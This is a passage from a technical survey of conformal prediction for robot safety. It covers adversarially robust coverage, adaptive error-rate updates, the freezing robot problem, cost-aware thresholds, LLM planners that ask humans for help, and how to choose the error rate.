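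If the real attack is stronger than the one used in calibration, the true labels get higher scores than calibration allowed for, and coverage falls below the target. If it is weaker or absent, coverage exceeds the target and the sets are larger than necessary. Since the engineer rarely knows the strength in advance, Qian and Xing ask which strengths keep coverage within a tolerance band, such as 88% to 92% for a 90% target. According to their approximation for small attacks, the width of this range of strengths depends on the tolerance and the network's sensitivity but not on the strength used in calibration, so calibrating with a stronger attack only moves the range upwards.

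In their experiments, calibration used attacks that changed brightness by 8 or 16 levels out of 255, and testing used a range of strengths around each. Coverage rose with the calibration strength, as predicted. The range of tolerable attacks also widened, which the approximation does not predict, perhaps because these attacks are too strong for the approximation to hold.

The experiments varied only the strength of the attack and used the single-step fast gradient sign method for training, calibration and testing. An attacker who takes many small steps can usually raise the true label's score further with the same permitted change. Coverage could then fall below the target even if the engineer had guessed the strength correctly.

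*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (2024) calibrates separately under each of several known attacks and uses the largest threshold. The guarantee then holds for each of those attacks, but a new attack that raises scores further can still break it. Robust coverage holds for any attack within its radius, including new ones.

The robust coverage guarantee applies only to changes within the radius. Qian and Xing report that RSCP failed to keep its coverage in preliminary CIFAR-100 trials with changes of 8 levels to each colour value. Over a whole image, such changes add up to a distance of about 1.7, 14 times the usual radius of 0.125.

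Sets calibrated on attacked images are small only if the network can still recognize the objects. Liu and colleagues found that strong attacks enlarged the sets of ordinary networks to nearly every label, and they conclude that engineers must also train the network on attacked images. Qian and Xing found that such training made the sets substantially smaller. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, two refined training methods often enlarged the prediction sets even though they made the top label more accurate under attack.

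*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots, using everyday disturbances instead of attacks. Its detector warns when a robot arm is about to fail at a task. The researchers added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate the detector. On one real robot system, its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that warned every time would have scored 0.73, so theirs was still not useful on that system. The researchers do not assume that the disturbed runs are exchangeable with the original ones, so test results, rather than a coverage guarantee, support the method.

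### Adjusting the sets after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about attacks or about the data. It watches its own misses and adjusts the error rate that it uses to build the next set. Let eₜ be 1 if the set at step t missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. The next error rate is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where α is the target and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

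Adding up these changes over T steps shows that the number of misses is exactly

αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T

Once the error rate falls to zero or below, the set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the rate rises again. The rate therefore never falls below −γ, and the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than (α₁ + γ)/γ. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, that is at most 11 extra misses, however long the robot runs. Over a long enough run, the share of misses is at most about 10%, even if an opponent chooses every input.

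The guarantee does not limit when the misses occur. In this example, the first 12 sets could all miss before the error rate reached zero. A run of hits makes the robot more vulnerable. After 100 in a row, the error rate would be 0.2, and the next 23 sets could all miss. An attacker could wait and cause the misses at a chosen moment, such as when a person steps in front of the robot. A larger γ shortens these streaks, but the sets then swing between too small and too large to use.

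The robot also has to learn the correct answer after each step. If it predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, it can measure the pedestrian's position a second later. Checking labels is much harder, since a robot that labels a person "tree" and drives past may never discover the mistake. If the attacker also controls the sensor used to check predictions, the robot could count wrong predictions as correct and shrink its prediction sets further.

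In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control. A bound on the average number of misses does not bound the chance that a particular run is safe, because one miss can cause a collision.

### Attacks that fall outside the radius

Robust coverage assumes an attacker who can slightly change an image's pixel values. An attacker in the robot's surroundings would more likely use a patch, which is a pattern printed on a wall, sign or piece of clothing. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) calls patches one of the most relevant threats to cars and robots. The attacker needs no access to the robot, and one pattern can work against every machine that uses the same perception model.

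A patch changes few pixels but changes them a lot. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by a distance of 1.7, which is seven times the radius of 0.25 used for ImageNet. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels that shifts each colour value by 0.5 moves the image by about 17. With σ = 0.5, r/σ would be about 35, and RCP1 would need a nominal coverage so close to 100% that no realistic calibration set could give a finite threshold, so every prediction set would contain every label.

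Certificates for patches avoid this problem by limiting the size of the changed area instead of the distance. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first one after finding that simple attacks broke most existing defences, which tried to clean up the image beforehand. These certificates protect a classifier's top label. VRCP's proof would also work for patches, because it requires only limits on the scores over all images the attacker could produce. The prediction sets would be useful only if a verifier could compute tight limits.

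If someone stands a cardboard figure in a corridor or hides a person behind a board, the camera records the scene correctly, and there is no clean image nearby for the guarantee to refer to. The attacker has changed the population of scenes. Zargarbashi and colleagues, in their work on proxy certificates, explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the distribution of clean inputs. False sensor data can break the guarantee even more easily. An attacker who replaces the camera feed with a recording of an empty room can change the image by any amount, so the robot needs other protection, such as a secure connection to the camera or a comparison with a second sensor.

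### From one image to a whole run

The guarantees above also cover only one image at a time, but a robot needs protection throughout a run. For 90% robust coverage of all 30 images in a short run, a union bound requires 99.67% robust coverage for each image. At r/σ = 0.5, RCP1 would then need nominal coverage of about 99.93%, and therefore about 1,500 calibration images, compared with 299 without an attacker.

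Treating the whole run as one large input does not help. If an attacker may change each of 30 images by r, the total distance is r√30, or about 5.5r, and r/σ rises from 0.5 to 2.7. The calculation would also be incomplete because the smoothing proof assumes that the clean input stays fixed, but an early attack can change the robot's path and therefore the later clean images.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do give a guarantee for whole runs, but it protects against shifts that the robot's own controller causes, not against altered images. Their score is the largest error that the robot's motion model makes during a run. They calculate how far a new controller could raise this score and add that amount to the threshold, much as RSCP adds r/σ.

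For a robot that moves through a fixed scene, the idea behind VRCP-C could in principle be combined with PwC, which already takes the worst detection error over all viewpoints in a room. Engineers would take the worst error over all viewpoints and all permitted changes to each view. The proof would still hold because each room would still contribute one score. With 400 rooms and 400 viewpoints in each, this would require 160,000 verifications, which would take about 13 days at the 7.2 seconds per image that Jeary and colleagues report for a CIFAR100 classifier. A detector is harder to verify because it has to find objects as well as label them. The verifier would have to bound the position of every box and prove that no permitted change makes a box disappear.

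## What caution costs and how it can be reduced

A cautious robot may take a longer route, abandon its task, stop in a bad place or take up a person's time. *Toward Crowd-Sensitive Path Planning* (2017) describes an everyday case in which a robot that must keep a large distance from people waits longer, moves more slowly or goes further round. Engineers must also supply labelled calibration cases and computing time. They can often reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. With more calibration rooms, for example, PwC needed a thinner margin and reached the goal more often.

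Some caution has no benefit. In *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), a planner rejects any action with a collision probability above 0.01. Earlier methods calculated only a loose upper bound on that probability. The bound exceeded 0.01 for every available action, so the robot stopped in front of an obstacle. With a more accurate calculation, the same robot found an acceptable action and drove on.

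### Price and gain in the main experiments

| Experiment | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| PwC instead of CP-avg, slower trials on a real robot | Collisions fell from 50% to 10% of trials | Margin of 0.73 m instead of 0.02 m |
| Calibrated map instead of top labels | Mission success rose from 65.6% to 96.7% | Paths 47% longer |
| Conformal shield at 99.5% instead of 95% coverage | Failures fell from 75% to 12.5% of runs | Stuck runs rose from 0% to 85.5% |
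| KnowNo instead of never asking, sorting food | Completed tasks rose from 38% to 74% | Questions at 58% of steps |
| VRCP-I instead of ordinary sets, CIFAR10 under weak attack | Coverage rose from 87.8% to 98.6% | Average set grew from 1.7 to 4.5 labels |

Caution raised task success in the map experiment because a run that broke a distance rule counted as a failure. If the researchers had counted every arrival as a success, however close the robot came to a person, caution would have appeared only to lengthen the paths. With the shield, caution lowered the completion rate because runs in which the robot got stuck did not count as completed.

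### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the freezing robot problem, which affects robots moving through crowds. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists.

Growing uncertainty is part of the cause. A simple predictor assumes that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from small random changes. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the region where the person might be. In a crowd, these regions soon merge and block the robot's way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth in uncertainty the uncertainty explosion.

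*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction cannot solve the whole problem. Even if the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk, each person's path takes up part of a fixed area, so the robot's best safe route gets worse with each person added, until none is left. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block the robot even with perfect prediction. When the planner is uncertain about people's paths, fewer people are enough to block it.

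People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot and the people together. It starts with separate predictions for each, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that depends on the distance d between two of the walkers:

1 − a · exp(−d² / 2h²)

With a = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would collide, 0.40 if they pass at distance h and 0.87 at 2h. In the most probable combination, the paths therefore bend around each other, and the robot follows its own path. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot dangerously aggressive. In the joint model, if a person keeps walking straight ahead, that counts as evidence that the person isn't cooperating, and the robot eventually goes around them.

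Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its evasive moves were hazardous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. However, the cooperative planner has no coverage guarantee and depends on people making room.

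*Frozone* (2020) avoids that assumption by acting earlier. It predicts which pedestrians are likely to box the robot in, marks the zone where this would happen and steers away from it. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

### When braking may not be safe

Large conformal margins can cause freezing too. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from checking. Its planner penalizes entering a margin instead of forbidding it, so it always has a plan to propose. A checker then approves the plan only if it keeps the required distance plus the calibrated margin from every tracked pedestrian at each predicted step. If the plan fails, the checker tests a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If all of these fail, the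 robot brakes.

Unlike many safety checkers, CoCoNav does not assume that braking is safe. Someone walking quickly behind the robot could run into it. Braking has to pass the same test, and if it fails, the robot still brakes but the step counts as uncertified. The theorem bounds the share of steps on which the robot is too close to someone by

δ + r + (share of steps with a missed pedestrian) + (share of uncertified steps)

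Here δ is the target error rate and r is an allowance that shrinks over time. If on 5% of steps no manoeuvre passes the safety check, for example because the scene is overcrowded, the bound rises by five percentage points and the guarantee becomes weaker.

The allowance shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ln T after T steps. With the method's saturation constant set to 1, it is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps, which is larger than most targets. The margin also grows with the number of people, because the nonconformity score is the square root of the sum of their squared prediction errors. If the error is 0.3 m for each of nine people, the score is 0.9 m, and the robot must add a margin of about that size to all nine. The proof requires only that the score is at least as large as each person's error, so the score could instead be the largest single error, which is 0.3 m in this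 example.

### Scores that adapt to the context

A single margin for every situation has to be wide enough for the difficult ones, so it is wider than the easy ones need. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict how much margin each case needs (*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*).

For object detection, the network uses 13 features of a box, such as its size, its position in the image and the detector's confidence, to predict an error for each side. Calibration then multiplies all the predicted errors by one factor, chosen so that the widened boxes reach the target coverage. With a factor of 1.2, predicted errors of 10 pixels for a small object and 60 for a large one become margins of 12 and 72 pixels. On a small on-board computer, this method cut the average interval width from 102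 to 51 pixels at 90% coverage and added about 3.5 milliseconds per image.

The guarantee of 90% coverage over all objects still holds, because the network only supplies a new nonconformity score, but it does not hold for particular groups of objects. Small objects had 94.2% coverage and large ones 84.7%, partly because the researchers set a lower training target for large objects. A person who looks large in the image is usually close to the robot, so coverage is lowest when there is least time to correct an error. Calibrating each size group separately would restore 90% coverage for large objects but would require larger margins for them.

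The same paper reports label sets 4.7% to 9.9% smaller than those from fixed scores. Part of this reduction probably comes from a lower threshold. The proof requires a particular score as the threshold, but the researchers average that score with three scores below it and one above. Coverage was under the 90% target on all five datasets, and as low as 88.0% on one.

They also tested margins for route planning, in five simulated environments with undetected glass, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's position.

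| Planner | Average success | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| No calibrated margin | 77.9% | – |
| One fixed margin | 87.8% | 10.7% |
| Margin from the network | 91.5% | 4.2% |

The extra lengths are averages of the figures for the five environments, and the paper's headline numbers are slightly higher, at 12.2% and 4.5%. The adaptive margin was better on both measures. Kumar and colleagues explain that it lets the robot pass closer in open areas and keeps more room at doorways and corners. But they found that the network reduces the margin in cluttered places to let the robot through, and clutter is where hidden obstacles are most likely. The calibration treats each point on a path as a separate case, so even a valid 90% guarantee would apply to individual points, not whole journeys.

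Ignoring harmless errors also reduces unnecessary caution. Suppose a robot often underestimates its distance from an obstacle by 0.5 m but rarely overestimates it by more than 0.1 m. A symmetric interval adds 0.5 m on both sides, although only overestimates are dangerous. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, estimate the two sides separately and adjust the interval to the robot's state. In simulations with random disturbances, both kinds of interval kept every run free of collisions, while a controller without them succeeded in at most 45% of runs.

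The asymmetric intervals let the robot pass closer to obstacles, though sometimes only slightly. In one navigation test, the closest approach in 100 runs fell from 1.3% of the obstacle's radius to 0.4%. The comparison gives no travel times, so it is unclear how much the robot benefited. The guarantee also holds as a long-run average, as with other adaptive conformal methods.

### Thresholds that weigh the cost of errors

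Adaptive conformal inference reacts in the same way to every miss, whether the robot brushes past a plant or drives into a person. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the reaction depend on the damage. They replace the miss indicator eₜ in the update rule with

Lₜ = eₜ (1 + βcₜ)

where cₜ is the severity of any safety violation, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity matters. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and β = 10, a harmless miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, as before. A miss with the worst possible violation lowers it by 0.109, which immediately makes the robot far more cautious.

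The long-run average of Lₜ equals α. Under this controller, a violation can happen only after a miss. Each violation therefore adds at least 1 to the total of Lₜ, so violations occur on at most a fraction α of steps. Each violation also adds β times its severity, so the average severity per step is at most α/β. A designer who tolerates violations on 10% of steps and an average severity of 0.01 would choose α = 0.1 and β = 10.

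This keeps the long-run guarantee on the number of errors and adds one on their severity. It gives no guarantee for a particular step or run, and the robot has to measure how severe each violation was. The proof also assumes that some allowed action always exists. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as the fallback, but Guo and colleagues do not assume that such a fallback is available.

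On a simulated hill-climbing car, with α = 0.1, the new rule cut violations from 5.98% to 1.53% of steps, but the task score worsened from −2.06 to −1.91 (lower is better). A designer could have done better by keeping the ordinary rule and choosing a stricter target.

| Rule | α | Violations | Average severity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
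| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

The ordinary rule with α = 0.01 beats the cost-aware rule with α = 0.1 in every column. On this benchmark, then, the cost-aware rule made the robot safer by making it more cautious, and did not reduce the downsides of caution. Its advantage is that the designer can set a limit on severity in advance, without searching for the right α.

### Training a planner to ask less

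*CoFineLLM* reduces the number of questions by changing the language model before calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the correct action and a wrong one. The penalty is proportional to how far the probability of the most likely wrong action exceeds the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the model gives the correct action 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, the penalty is based on 0.10. If the correct action is outside the set, this penalty is almost zero, so the model first learns to include the correct action and then to exclude wrong ones. The program recalculates the cut-off at intervals because it shifts as the model changes.

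The researchers tested a small model on missions in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a key. The comparison model was fine-tuned the same way but without the penalty.

| Target coverage | Help rate without penalty | Help rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% of steps | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At 95%, the share of missions the robot completed without asking a question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, since the original model asked at every step. The penalty helped least at the strictest target, where the robot asked the most questions.

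The usual guarantee for whole missions still holds if the finished model is calibrated on missions that were not used in fine-tuning. CoFineLLM uses a calibration set during training. The paper says the final calibration set may be different, but it describes only one set, and reusing that set would weaken the guarantee slightly. In 80 missions with new objects and a different grid, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6% and coverage was 98.1%. The guarantee does not cover such missions, so these results are only encouraging evidence.

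### When the helper has too many questions

Reducing the number of questions matters most if people answer less accurately when asked many. The experiments with KnowNo and ENCP cannot show whether they do, because the helpers in them never err. Sinha and colleagues warn about overwhelmed operators but give no measurements. In aviation and hospitals, people who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or ignore them. A robot that waits for an answer is harder to ignore than an alarm, but a tired helper can still approve the first option without looking.

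Many of a robot's questions are unnecessary. In KnowNo's kitchen tasks, the robot's first choice was right 62% of the time, so at most 38% of tasks needed a question, but the robot asked in 67%. In at least 43% of the cases where it asked, the helper therefore only confirmed what the robot would have done anyway. Helpers could easily learn to expect that the robot's first choice is right.

Even a small error rate in the helper's answers can cancel the benefit of a stricter coverage target. By CoFineLLM's figures, moving from 95% to 96% coverage in a ten-step mission raises the expected number of questions from 0.97 to 1.33 and lowers the tolerated failure rate by one percentage point. If the helper gets 2.8% of answers wrong, the additional 0.36 questions add one point of failures, which cancels the gain. If the extra questions also make the helper less careful, the stricter target makes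 the robot less safe.

### Choosing α

The right error rate depends on what a miss costs compared with a needless stop. Suppose a delivery robot loses one minute with each needless stop. One miss in a hundred leads to a collision, and the operator considers a collision as bad as 1,000 lost minutes. A miss then costs 10 minutes on average. The expected cost per object is

10 × α + 1 × (rate of needless stops)

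The stop rates in the table are invented but plausible. The attack columns assume an attacker who can add dangerous labels to prediction sets but cannot remove true ones.

| α | Needless stops | Cost | Needless stops under attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 1.02 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 60% | 0.61 | 95% | 0.96 |

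Without an attacker, α = 0.01 is best. Lowering α to 0.001 would avoid nine misses per 1,000 objects, a benefit equal to saving 90 minutes, but would add 400 stops. If one miss in ten led to a collision, each miss would be as bad as losing 100 minutes, and 0.001 would be best. If stopping were risky, for example on a road, and each stop were as bad as losing five minutes, 0.05 would be best.

Engineers who calibrate each class separately can set a different α for each one, such as a lower α for people than for trees. But α = 0.001 would require at least 999 labelled examples of people.

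An attacker who can cause stops changes the best α from 0.01 to 0.05, because attacks add more stops at smaller values of α, where the cut-off is lower. If "person" needs a probability of only 0.03 to enter the set, an attacker has to raise that probability much less than if it needs 0.10. Attacks that added the same number of stops at every α would increase the time lost without changing the best α. When a miss counts as 100 lost minutes, 0.001 remains the best α even under attack.

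Loosening α during an attack is risky, because the same attacker may also be able to hide a person, and a looser threshold makes that easier. Reducing the time lost to each stop would be safer. A robot that slows down and checks a second sensor might lose ten seconds instead of a minute. In the example, the cost under attack at α = 0.01 would then fall from 0.70 to 0.20, and 0.01 would again be better than 0.05.
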